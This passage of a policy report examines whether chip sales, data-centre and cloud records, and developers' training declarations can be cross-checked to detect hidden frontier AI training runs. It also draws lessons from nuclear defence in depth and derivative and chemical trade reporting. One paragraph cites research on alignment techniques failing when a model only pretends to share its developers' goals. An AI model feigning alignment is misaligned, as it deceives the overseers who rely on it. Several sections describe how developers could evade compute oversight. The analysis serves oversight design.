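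Developers that design their own chips leave even fewer records. Foundries omit Google's own chips from their quarterly reports because Google is an approved designer, and no outside chip company has an invoice showing how many Google installed for its own use.

### Landlords and tenants

Colocation divides the records among more companies. When BIS redesigned an approval program for data centers in January 2025, it acknowledged that different parties might own the data center, guard the building, own the computers, control digital access to them and use the computing (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). BIS has since abolished the program, but data centers still divide the work this way.

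Suppose a landlord in Norway leases a hall to a cloud company, which installs 2,000 H100s and rents them to a developer. The chip seller's record has the cloud company's name and the landlord's address. The landlord's meter shows a load of about 3 megawatts, and the cloud company's bills show the developer's chip-hours. If the cloud company trains its own models instead of renting out the chips, there are no such bills, and the landlord can report little more than that the chips were in use.

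The remote-access rule doesn't fit this arrangement neatly. WilmerHale reads it as applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, which could describe both the landlord and the tenant. Exporters must also ask about "the foreign data center's" customers. The landlord could truthfully name the cloud company as its only customer and know nothing about the developer, so an exporter would have to ask the cloud company as well.

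### Resellers

When a developer rents computing power through a reseller, the cloud provider bills the reseller. The developer's name appears only in the reseller's own records, which no regulator routinely receives.

This can make the provider's records overstate or understate how much compute a single developer uses. A reseller that buys 30 million H100-hours for 20 small customers looks like one customer with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the EU threshold. A developer that buys the same amount through five resellers doesn't appear by name.

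The remote-access rule covers customers with links to restricted countries even when they buy through a reseller. Katten warns that an opaque reseller or broker can bring a data center under the license requirement even in an allied country. It recommends that operators forbid resale to restricted companies and keep the right to audit their customers. Such an audit could reveal the developer's name, but the operator would normally keep the results to itself. The operator also has much less reason to ask about a reseller's customers if they are all American or European.

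### Older chips and chips outside US control

The monthly export reports began in November 2026, so they will include the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025 only if someone ships the chips again to one of the five listed countries.

The remote-access rule can still apply to an old chip if its use changes, but the owner may not realize this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that suppliers have to warn recipients only in transactions on or after the day the rule took effect. A data center that bought its chips in 2024 has the same duty as later buyers, but its supplier did not have to warn it.

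BIS also claims that a 2023 control, which requires a license for exports "for" a restricted company, already covered some of these older clusters. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says this includes chips in other countries if the restricted company bought them or remotely used more than half of the data center's computing. BIS wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves, though Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first. These disclosures could fill in some of the missing history, but Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and a company that shares that view has little reason to report itself.

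Chips that a Chinese company designs and a Chinese factory makes for use in China don't appear in any of the US filings. Putting American chips into foreign-made servers doesn't remove them from those filings, because the remote-access rule still applies to them. Developers' duties don't depend on where the chips came from, so a Chinese company that trains a model on Chinese chips must still notify the European Commission if the model passes 10²⁵ FLOP and the company puts it on the EU market. The Commission would then have the developer's figure but no seller's record to compare it with.

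### Changes of use after a lawful sale

An exporter's evidence about a data center's customers describes them at the time of the sale. If the data center later takes on a large restricted customer, its billing records show the change immediately, but the exporter's records stay the same. BIS finds out if the operator applies for the license it now needs. It may also find out from the exporter, because *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says that a party that learns of such a change may have to notify BIS.

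For unreported training runs, a change in how chips are used matters more. A customer may rent 30,000 H100s to answer users' questions and then use them to train a model. The owner, customer, address and number of chip-hours can all stay the same, so none of the US chip or data center filings would change, even if the provider noticed a different pattern of power use or network traffic. Only the developer might have to declare anything.

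### A speed, a share and a total

A second set of problems arises because the rules use different units. The remote-access rule measures the *speed* of the chips a restricted company can use, while the AI laws in Europe and California measure the *total* computation that went into a model. BIS's 2023 control, as BIS now reads it, uses the restricted company's *share* of a data center.

| Law | What it measures | Threshold | Who has the duty |
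|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | Combined speed of chips available to restricted companies | 12 million aggregate TPP | The exporter, or whoever holds the chips |
| BIS's 2023 control | A restricted company's share of a data center's computing | More than 50% | The exporter |
| EU AI Act | Floating-point operations in training | 10²⁵ | A developer that puts the model on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Integer or floating-point operations in training | 10²⁶, plus revenue above $500 million for some duties | The developer |
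| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Integer or floating-point operations in training | 10²⁶, plus revenue above $500 million | The developer |

To convert the remote-access threshold into a training run, an official first needs the definition of TPP. Sheppard defines it as a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each number, with a multiply-accumulate counted as two operations. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold of 12 million, or 334 of the newer B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks.

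At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, the conversion goes like this:

- 12 million ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- 7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.40 = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- 10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 386 days

Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 3,250 H100s for 10²⁵ FLOP and 32,500 for 10²⁶.

The answer also depends on precision. An H100 runs about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, but its TPP is the same because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. TPP alone therefore doesn't show which precision the developer used. If the developer trained in 8-bit at the same utilization, the 386 days would fall to 193.

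TPP measures speed, so it also leaves out how long the chips run. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for one day exceeds 12 million TPP but performs only about 3 × 10²² FLOP, far too little to concern a regulator of frontier models. If it rents 700 H100s for three years, it stays below 12 million TPP but could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold.

The share test selects different cases again. A company that uses 300 of the 500 H100s in a small data center has 60% of the center's computing power, or about 4.7 million TPP. Renting 1,000 of the 5,000 H100s in a larger one would give it almost 16 million TPP but only a 20% share.

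In May 2025 BIS used yet another unit, the megawatt. Sheppard notes that its guidance drew exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,472 watts per GPU, 10 megawatts can power about 6,800 H100s, while 758 H100s need about 1.1 megawatts.

The speed and total-computation thresholds in the revoked Executive Order 14110 were much closer together than today's. A cluster just large enough to need reporting, with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, could complete a reportable run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days at 40% utilization, so there was a good chance that both reports would exist. Today's thresholds mostly cover different activities. An operator that rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to a Chinese online shop for running a chatbot needs a license, but no developer law requires a training declaration for that work. An American developer can perform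 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in Virginia and come under California's law without anyone filing a data center report with BIS.

### What counts as training, and for whom

Laws that count computing operations differ in which ones they include. The EU AI Act's introductory recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer, but its definition doesn't mention artificial data. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 2 × 10²⁵ for generating data, the EU total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, but under a narrow reading of SB 53 the model is still below California's threshold.

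Both laws count later training toward the original run's total. A developer that spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a model in March and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning in October has passed California's 10²⁶ threshold, although neither job does alone. The cloud provider will have recorded two jobs, seven months apart. An official who compared the declared total with either job would find a large gap, even if the developer had reported accurately.

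The laws differ more when one company builds on another company's model. Suppose a startup takes an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 4 × 10²⁵ of its own. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a developer in its own right if it uses more than a third of the original computation, which the startup has done. SB 53 does not cover the startup, because the law applies only to developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶. The startup's cloud bill will show 4 × 10²⁵ even if its European paperwork gives the model's full total of 1.3 × 10²⁶.

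Revenue tests create another kind of difference. SB 53's framework and risk-summary duties depend on the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates over the previous calendar year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed $2 per hour. A well-funded startup could pay for this while earning almost nothing. California would still require it to publish a report on its new model, but not to send the state summaries of internal risk.

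Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue test. Such tests may be a sensible way to spare small companies the cost of compliance, but officials can't tell from chip or cloud records whether a developer meets one. New York's RAISE Act originally had a test based on computing costs instead. The version the legislature passed in 2025 generally covered a model only if the computing for it had also cost more than $100 million. A cloud provider could have checked that figure against its bills, although the same computation can cost different customers very different amounts.

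These differences may change. Ansari notes that the computation used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, while the EU threshold has no formula for updating automatically. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶, which would match California's number but not its rules on what to count.

### The remote-access rule's unsettled terms

Operators can also disagree about what the remote-access rule requires them to measure. It treats data centers as *linked* if their networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", even if the link is purely digital. Most large clouds connect their sites in some way, so the definition could cover a whole international network or only a few sites that operate as one.

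Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of three sites. Each site then has about 6.3 million TPP, or 19 million in total if the sites are linked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the definition to be technically difficult to apply and tells companies to document their methodology. That is good advice for an operator, but two operators may document different methods, and an official who added their figures would get a meaningless total. Linked sites also can't necessarily train one model together, because a connection fast enough to balance users' requests between cities may be much too slow for training.

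If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at one site, the rule doesn't clearly settle whether to combine their totals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The firm expects operators to need a measure that covers their whole customer base, whereas Katten recommends tracking the total for each customer group. Combining the totals makes sense if the aim is to limit how much American computing power reaches restricted countries. The total for each group is far more useful for finding a training run, because 1,200 chips divided among three unrelated companies probably aren't training one model.

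The undefined phrase "significant volume" decides which existing services need a license by 17 February 2027, but it is probably less of a problem. WilmerHale, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) all connect it to the 12 million TPP threshold, which seems the best reading. If "significant" meant something lower, a data center would need a license to provide an old customer with an amount of computing that it could sell freely to a new one. Legal 500 points out that the rule still leaves open what happens to an operator that applies on time but has no answer by the deadline.

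The exception for recommender systems is less clear, because the preamble appears to limit it to 90 days and the regulation does not. US courts generally give the text of a regulation more weight than its preamble, so the exception probably continues after 90 days, but Katten advises companies to confirm this before relying on it. Until BIS clarifies the rule, two operators with identical customers might file different documents, one a short report and the other a license application. An official who counted only one kind of document would miss some of the computing.

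### Do different aims justify different definitions?

The obvious defense of all this is that the laws have different aims. BIS (2026) wants to keep companies from getting around its export restrictions, so the customer's nationality matters. The size of the customer's training run may not, since a Chinese military contractor could benefit from inference as well. California is concerned with catastrophic risks from the most capable models, and the EU regulates products on its market.

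That defense is largely right. A California threshold of 12 million TPP would cover many universities and companies that never train a frontier model. If BIS used 10²⁵ FLOP, an operator couldn't tell whether it needed a license without knowing how much computation its customer had performed.

Reconciling the records doesn't require identical thresholds, though. If a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP appears in the EU's records but not California's, that isn't a discrepancy, because California doesn't require developers to report it. An official can also convert TPP into FLOP if they know the precision, utilization and dates. The contents of the records pose more serious obstacles.

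Suppose a Chinese developer rents 10,000 H100s from a Norwegian data center, trains a model for 88 days and releases it in the EU. This is one of the few cases in which both US export rules and the EU's AI rules apply. The operator's license application to BIS should list the customer, its parent company and about 158 million TPP. The developer's documentation for the EU's AI Office can state a total of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a training time of 88 days. If the chips ran at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, the figures in the two documents agree almost exactly.

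An official who had both files might still not know that they described the same computing. The EU's list of required documentation doesn't specifically include which data center the developer used. The license application may give only a rental period of months or years, without dates for individual jobs. The two files may name different subsidiaries, and nothing requires the same company number in both. If the developer also used a second cluster in China, the Norwegian capacity could account for only part of the run, and neither file would necessarily show how much.

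Chip records have a similar weakness. The monthly export reports include a product code, or SKU, but National Law Review's list of required contents doesn't include serial numbers. Every unit of a product has the same SKU, so if 5,000 H100s arrive in Malaysia and 5,000 later turn up in another country, the reports alone can't show whether they are the same chips.

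## When do several imperfect layers amount to defense in depth?

Every record in the supply chain has gaps, so an official who relies on any one of them will miss some unreported training runs. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem, since any pump, valve or operator may fail. Their answer is *defense in depth*, which means protecting a plant with several safeguards so that the failure of one does not defeat the whole. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by a group that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, arranges the safeguards in five levels:

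1. Careful design and construction prevent faults.
2. Control systems detect faults and correct them.
3. Safety systems contain the kinds of accident that the designers planned for.
4. Staff limit the damage from a worse accident.
5. Emergency services protect people outside the plant if radioactive material escapes.

Each level takes over when the one before it fails. This works only if the cause of that failure doesn't also disable the next level, so the advisers call independence "a key element", and the IAEA's safety principles call it a necessary one. A flood can undermine that independence by both causing an accident and disabling the equipment meant to control it.

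A fault that disables several safeguards at once is a *common-cause failure*. Engineers guard against it through separation, such as putting backup pumps in different rooms, and through diversity, such as using pumps of different designs so they don't share a defect. The advisers also warn that having several safeguards doesn't justify running a plant with one missing.

### The arithmetic of three layers

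Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the chances that chip records, data center and cloud records, and developers' reports expose a particular hidden run. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Suppose each of three layers catches half of the hidden runs that reach it. Out of 1,000 hidden runs, the first layer catches 500, the second catches 250 of the remaining 500, and the third catches 125 of the remaining 250. Together they catch 875, or 87.5%. This calculation assumes that each later layer does as well on the runs that earlier layers missed as it would on hidden runs in general.

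That assumption fails if the layers share a blind spot. Suppose 30% of hidden runs take place where none of the three layers can expose them, perhaps because the developer owns everything involved. If each layer still catches half of all hidden runs, it must catch about 71% of those outside the blind spot (50 of every 70). If the layers' misses are otherwise independent, all three miss only about 2% of the runs outside the blind spot, since 0.286³ ≈ 0.023. Together, the layers then catch 0.70 × 0.977, or about 68%, of all hidden runs.

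| Layers, each catching half of hidden runs | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|
| One | 50% |
| Three, independent | 87.5% |
| Three, with a shared blind spot of 30% | 68% |
| Ten, independent | 99.9% |
| Ten, with a shared blind spot of 30% | Just under 70% |
| Any number that always fail together | 50% |

Going from three layers to ten adds less than two percentage points when all the layers share the blind spot. A government in that position would do better to look for one layer that covers the missing 30%.

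The detection and false-alarm rates in these examples are illustrative, because no one has measured them for reports about AI computing. Measuring them may be hard even with good data. The IAEA's advisers list common-cause effects among the things that are difficult to quantify in a nuclear plant, even though plant operators have decades of records.

### What researchers have found about AI safeguards that fail together

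The same question arises for the techniques that developers use to make AI models behave safely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) starts with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if their failures always coincide.

Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI ability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Three of the techniques are cheap to add to today's training methods. All three train a model on judgments by people or other AI systems, and the same five conditions might make them fail. The techniques that are vulnerable to fewer conditions cost more or produce less capable models. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests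 on argument rather than experiments.

The same pattern could easily appear in reporting duties. The easiest new report for a company to produce is one compiled from a database it already has, and that report will repeat any error in the database. Suppose two independent layers each catch half of hidden runs, so that together they catch 75%. A third report copied from the second adds nothing, while an independent whistleblower program that catches only 20% of runs raises the total to 80%. Dung and Mai likewise recommend that researchers often favor techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail under the same conditions as other techniques.

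### A developer can choose the gap

Pumps don't decide when to break, but a developer that wants to hide a training run can look for the place where officials are least likely to find it. Baker and colleagues argue that a system of verification is therefore about as strong as its weakest part. Several layers might catch 87.5% of secret jobs on *known* clusters, while officials find only 20% of the runs on secret clusters. A developer that knows this will build a secret cluster, if it can afford one, and the figure that matters is 20%. (Cost can change the choice. A second data center is expensive, so some developers may accept a higher risk of being caught.)

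One trick may also defeat several methods that seem quite different. Wasil and colleagues note that a developer could disguise a data center as a power plant or place it inside one. The electricity might then never cross the public grid, where officials could measure it, and satellites would detect the waste heat at a site where heat is normal.

### Do the reports have separate origins?

To judge how independent the reports are, an official has to trace each figure back to the person or instrument that first recorded it, rather than count the reports.

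Suppose an exporter, under the remote-access rule, asks a data center in Norway about its customers. The data center has checked a customer's papers, found no link to a restricted country and said so in a know-your-customer (KYC) statement, which the exporter copies into its own file. If the customer lied about its owners, both files are wrong, but they match, which might make the lie look more credible to an official who compares them. The exporter's file would count as a second source if the exporter had searched company registers itself, though it could still miss an owner who appears in no register.

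Independence is also hard to preserve when one company works at several points in the chain. Google is the clearest case because it does everything from designing AI chips to training the Gemini models. Its chip inventory, usage records and declaration of a training run could all draw on the same internal systems. If an employee mislabels a training cluster as one that answers users' questions, the error may appear in all three, even if no one intends to deceive. For such a company, three layers that each catch half of hidden runs might together catch little more than half.

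Meta is a milder case. It also runs its own data centers, but it buys many of its chips from Nvidia, which keeps its own record of the sales.

Some outside evidence exists even for Google. The foundry knows how many wafers it processed, the electricity supplier has its own meter readings, and many employees know what the company trained. Baker and colleagues count 1,254 credited contributors in the Gemini paper. They also point out that Google trained the first Gemini on fully deterministic infrastructure, where repeating a calculation gives exactly the same result. An inspector who repeats part of such a run can look for an exact match without allowing for rounding errors. Google's control of its own hardware could therefore make this check easier, although it also makes the company's reports less independent.

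When independent levels of protection against a fault aren't feasible, as with the sudden failure of a reactor's pressure vessel, nuclear engineers choose the materials more carefully, inspect the vessel periodically and build in a larger safety margin. A regulator could treat a company like Google similarly, with regular inspections and a lower threshold for asking questions, instead of asking it to file more reports.

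The office that checks the reports can also be a common cause of failure. In *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, Gregoire concludes that the layers protecting a nuclear site aren't independent, because fences and alarms can detect or delay an intruder but all rely on someone to respond. Chip, cloud and developer reports likewise all depend on the office to match them and investigate. If it has too few staff or no legal power to ask questions, every layer fails at once.

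### False alarms

More layers also produce more mistaken accusations. Suppose officials make 1,000 checks, each covering one cluster over one period, and two of the clusters contain a hidden run. Each layer flags a hidden run half the time and an honest cluster 5% of the time, and errors are independent.

If officials act on any flag, an honest cluster avoids suspicion only if none of the three layers flags it, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If officials wait for at least two flags, the chance falls to 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, but they will also miss more real cases.

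| Officials act on | False alarms | Hidden runs caught, on average | Flagged clusters that have a hidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 142 | 1.75 of 2 | About 1 in 82 |
| Two flags of three | 7 | 1 of 2 | About 1 in 8 |
| All three flags | 0.1 | 0.25 of 2 | About 2 in 3 |

The first rule would burden 142 honest operators, and the second would miss half the hidden runs. Acting only when all three flags appear would spare almost every honest operator but would usually catch none of the hidden runs.

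The layers can also share errors that make honest operators look suspicious. Officials might use the same outdated utilization figure in all three comparisons, so that each one flags an efficient new cluster. Suppose this makes all three layers flag the same 2% of honest clusters, while each layer's overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%. The two-flag rule then produces about 23 false alarms per 1,000 honest clusters, compared with 7 if the layers' errors were independent. Agreement between the layers is strong evidence only if their false alarms have different causes.

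### From a query to an audit to an inspection

When officials find a mismatch, they should first ask the operator to explain it, because most mismatches will have ordinary explanations. The operator might reply that 2,000 chips were still in a warehouse at the end of the quarter and attach the delivery record. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, officials can audit the bills, serial numbers and job records behind the report. An inspection comes last, because inspectors may need to enter the data center, count chips and examine valuable code.

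Suppose officials query the operator after any flag. The query clears nine out of ten honest operators, and an audit clears nine out of ten of the remaining honest operators. Each step also wrongly clears one in ten hidden runs.

| Step | Honest operators | Hidden runs, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 142 | 1.75 |
| Audit | 14 | 1.6 |
| Inspection | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Inspectors would visit about three sites, and about half of those would have a hidden run. This is better on both counts than requiring two flags before doing anything, which catches one run and troubles seven honest operators. The method requires 144 queries, so it depends on queries being easy to send and answer.

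A query also warns a dishonest developer. Officials can reduce this risk by getting copies of the cloud provider's and chip seller's records before they contact the developer. They could also skip the query if several layers with separate origins have flagged the same cluster.

Baker and colleagues propose a similar ladder for agreements between countries. It starts with requests for clarification, for which they recommend permanent consultative commissions like those in arms control. The next step is a focused investigation, in which inspectors take larger samples and interview more staff in the suspect area. Being investigated is burdensome, which gives companies and countries a reason to keep good records.

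If doubt remains, inspectors could ask for more intrusive access or even a temporary shutdown of some clusters. Baker and colleagues would reserve a shutdown for extreme cases, since it could be very expensive. They also discuss partial penalties for cases that stay ambiguous. Without such penalties, a developer could commit a series of small violations that are each too uncertain to punish but add up to a large one.

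### Six approaches to verification

Reports from companies are only one way to build redundancy. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, but by "layer" they mean a group of similar methods that could in principle do the whole job, from checking declared work to finding secret clusters.

| Approach | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip keeps a trustworthy log of its own activity | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and old chips may need replacing |
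| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data passing between chips for analysis | The best versions require new hardware next to the chips |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices help show whether declared work adds up | The measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what employees tell them | Employees may lie well |
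| National intelligence | Spy agencies collect evidence | Other countries may find it hard to confirm |

Baker and colleagues argue for redundancy partly because the approaches have different weaknesses. A flaw in a chip's security features doesn't stop an engineer from reporting a violation. The approaches can also protect each other. An expert with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know if it secretly changed a chip's design. Trying to defeat the chip's log by changing the design therefore creates potential whistleblowers.

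Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", which seems somewhat generous. Taps and sensors would both feed an analysis that probably has to run on a trusted cluster, so a flaw in that cluster could undermine both. Whistleblower programs and interviews would both struggle against a small group chosen by the developer for its loyalty. As AI takes over more engineering work, fewer people may know about any given training run, which would weaken both. It may be safer to think of the six as two or three groups of partly independent layers.

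Baker and colleagues expect that determined violators could get around the technical approaches until researchers make substantial progress. They also plan for an unusually difficult case, in which a government coordinates its chip designers, factories, cloud providers and developers to deceive an outside inspector. That government would influence every company report in the country, so the reports would not be independent of one another. A regulator overseeing ordinary domestic competitors can rely more on differences between their records.

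### Is AI computing separate enough to govern?

Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology doubts the whole approach. According to Ansari, Mueller sees AI compute as "just distributed computing". A government that wanted to regulate it as a general capability would, in his view, have to control the whole system of connected computers, and he considers that unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest skeptical position in the literature.

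In *It's Just Distributed Computing: Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that "AI" is not a useful name for what governments want to govern, which he sees as a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software that has been developing for decades. On this view, "governing AI" would mean governing semiconductors, cloud companies, the internet, data and software together. He adds that large machine-learning applications have been part of this system since the rise of the internet and raised the same public concerns then.

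If he is right, chip and cloud reports share a very large blind spot. Both cover specialized chips in data centers, so neither would reveal a training run spread across ordinary computers.

His argument is more convincing against controlling AI in general than against requiring reports on the largest training runs. A regulator can ask who is using 38,000 H100s for three months without controlling all computing. Computing at that scale requires specialized, expensive equipment that only a few companies can supply. Small models don't require such equipment, but the reporting thresholds mostly exclude them.

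The distinction depends on frontier training staying concentrated, which may change. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) separate distributed training, where a developer spreads a run across several clusters, from decentralized training, where a community of volunteers contributes computing power. Policymakers often confuse the two. A distributed run on rented AI chips still leaves sales records and cloud bills, even if no single site looks important, but a decentralized run on home computers may leave neither.

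Ansari reports that Kryś and colleagues found startups had already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. One of these, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results between sites only once every 38 minutes, so a cloud provider looking for the constant data traffic of an ordinary training run might not recognize it. But training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. Kryś and colleagues were unsure whether such methods could keep up with the frontier.

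Ansari also cites RAND's calculation that a developer could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 10,000 jobs of that size, and arranging and coordinating them would give officials other things to look for.

Baker and colleagues concede that training on thousands of consumer devices would defeat the approaches that rely on AI chips, including taps and sensors. They think whistleblower programs might still work, because a network that large would probably involve many accomplices.

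## What has double reporting achieved in other fields?

Regulators have long compared two parties' reports of the same event in fields such as derivatives trading, the chemical trade and nuclear power. (Tax authorities also compare employers' wage reports with workers' tax returns.) The public record from these fields contains far more clerical mismatches than cases of cheating.

### Both sides of a derivatives trade

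A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. During the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to find out which firms had made which bets with whom. The EU responded with the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), which has required both parties to report each trade since 2014. About 184,000 companies were reporting in 2025, according to the *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator.

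Reports are due by the next business day. They go to a trade repository, a company that stores them, checks them and gives regulators access. The repository reconciles them in two steps:

- *Pairing* finds the two reports of the same trade. It relies on a trade ID that both parties should use and on a standard code for each company, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI).
- *Matching* compares the details in the paired reports, such as the price, the amount and the end date.

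Suppose a bank and an airline agree on a fuel contract worth €10 million. If the airline reports €1 million by mistake, the two reports can be paired but their values don't match, and both firms can see which figure to check. If the airline enters the wrong trade ID, the reports can't be paired. The regulator then sees what look like two trades, each reported by only one side, so a typing error looks the same as two failures to report.

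Mistakes of this kind were very common. Only 40% of trades matched properly in the first official figure ESMA disclosed, according to FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*. Reconciliation had improved by the time of ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020*, but ESMA still called it unsatisfactory. About 47% of open derivatives, or some 20 million, had no partner, as ESMA said when it announced the findings. A later report from ESMA counted about 5 million unpaired derivatives, but only among those it considered "reconcilable". That number isn't directly comparable with the 20 million. (A trade with a company outside the EU, for example, may have only one EU report, so there is nothing to pair it with.)

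In 2024 the EU changed the reporting format. All repositories now use the same template, and derivatives without an international securities number have a standard product code. Repositories rejected about 20% of reports when the new format began, according to ESMA's *2024 Report on quality and use of data* (2025), and firms had to convert 12 million open derivatives. By February 2025 the rejection rate was between 1% and 2.5%.

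Pairing also improved, as the share of records that ESMA flagged as unpaired fell from about 30% in mid-2024 to between 10% and 12% at the end of 2025. ESMA attributes much of the improvement in data to the common template and product code. The new format's effect is hard to isolate because the mid-2024 figure came soon after the switch, when many firms were still adjusting. National regulators also contacted 86 reporting firms about 228 problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 of those cases.

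Even the improved rate of 10% to 12% leaves roughly 3.5 to 4.2 million of about 35 million open records to investigate. A mismatch doesn't show which party made the mistake, so regulators often have to ask both, and the two may be in different countries.

Some mismatches come from the design of the form. One field is for the name of the index behind a derivative and accepts any text, so one party might write "3-month Euribor" and the other "EURIBOR 3M". ESMA now plans to treat differences in that field more leniently. Other mismatches come from late reports, which made up about 7% of daily submissions in early 2021. If one party reports a day after the other, its report will appear to be missing until it arrives.

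Two-sided reporting can expose a company that fails to report a trade, because its partner's report has no match. ESMA estimated that between 3.2 and 3.7 million open derivatives were missing from the reports on any given day in 2020. In its work on EMIR, ESMA treats such gaps as data quality problems and doesn't identify any as a deliberate attempt to hide a trade. National regulators imposed only two sanctions or other measures for EMIR reporting breaches in 2024, including one fine of €90,000. Some trades may still have been hidden, because the repository receives no report if both parties agree not to file one.

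### Is the second report worth its cost?

The United States generally requires only one party to report a derivatives trade, and the EU has considered moving in that direction. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) lists two-sided reporting as one of the three largest sources of cost in EU transaction reporting, and as the largest for companies outside finance. Most of that cost comes from reconciliation, since firms need staff and software to investigate every mismatch and send corrections.

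ESMA estimates that firms spend between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year on EMIR and two related reporting regimes. The range is wide because ESMA scaled up a small survey in three ways. The authorities that took part in its review spend about €19 million a year on the same regimes, so firms bear nearly all the cost.

It is unclear how much of this would disappear with one-sided reporting. Deloitte's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of simplification scenarios under MiFIR, EMIR and SFTR Transaction Reporting* (2026), the study behind ESMA's figures, considered three interim reforms that would all cut back two-sided reporting. The evidence on them was mostly qualitative, and Deloitte couldn't calculate the net benefit of any of them. For one of the related regimes, which covers loans of securities and similar deals, the industry body ICMA puts the average cost at €4.6 million a year per firm, or between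 €0.17 and €0.75 per report. These figures include all the costs of reporting under that regime, not just those of the second side.

ESMA decided against full one-sided reporting because regulators would lose an independent source for checking trades. As a compromise, it recommends that a bank report for both sides when it trades with a company outside finance. These companies make up about 55% of those required to report but account for less than 10% of reported trades, so the change would relieve many firms while affecting little of the data.

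The compromise gives up more independence than it seems to, because if the bank writes both sides of the report, they will agree even when the bank is wrong. ESMA would still require the customer to supply any details the bank can't be expected to have, and a separate rule requires the two parties to compare their portfolios privately. Those checks can catch honest mistakes, but they are weaker against a bank that wants to mislead the regulator, since the regulator no longer receives the customer's own account of the trade.

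### Chemical exports and imports

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 bans chemical weapons but allows trade in many chemicals that could help make them. Each year, members must declare how much of certain chemicals they imported and exported, and from or to which countries. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that these are national totals for each chemical. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the exporter's total with the importer's.

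A difference between the exporting and importing countries' declarations counts as a *transfer discrepancy* if it exceeds the treaty's annual declaration threshold for that chemical (OPCW, 2022). The threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals, the least restricted group, and one tonne for most chemicals in the more restricted Schedule 2. If one country declares that it exported 200 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to a neighbor, and the neighbor declares imports of 160 tonnes, the 40-tonne gap is a discrepancy. If the neighbor had declared 175 tonnes, the 25-tonne gap would not count. The rule spares officials many minor queries, but it also means that 25 tonnes could go missing without any follow-up.

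National totals are much harder to reconcile than individual trades. The OPCW can see the 40-tonne gap but not which shipment caused it, so each government has to check with its own companies. Errors can also cancel out. If the importer leaves out one 50-tonne shipment and counts another of the same size twice, the totals match.

A gap of this kind can easily arise without any cheating:

- A ship leaves in December and arrives in January, so the two countries count its cargo in different years.
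- A company doesn't know that it has to report a chemical, or one government covers a weak mixture that the other ignores.
- An exporter names the country where the cargo changes ships, while the importer names the country where it began its journey.
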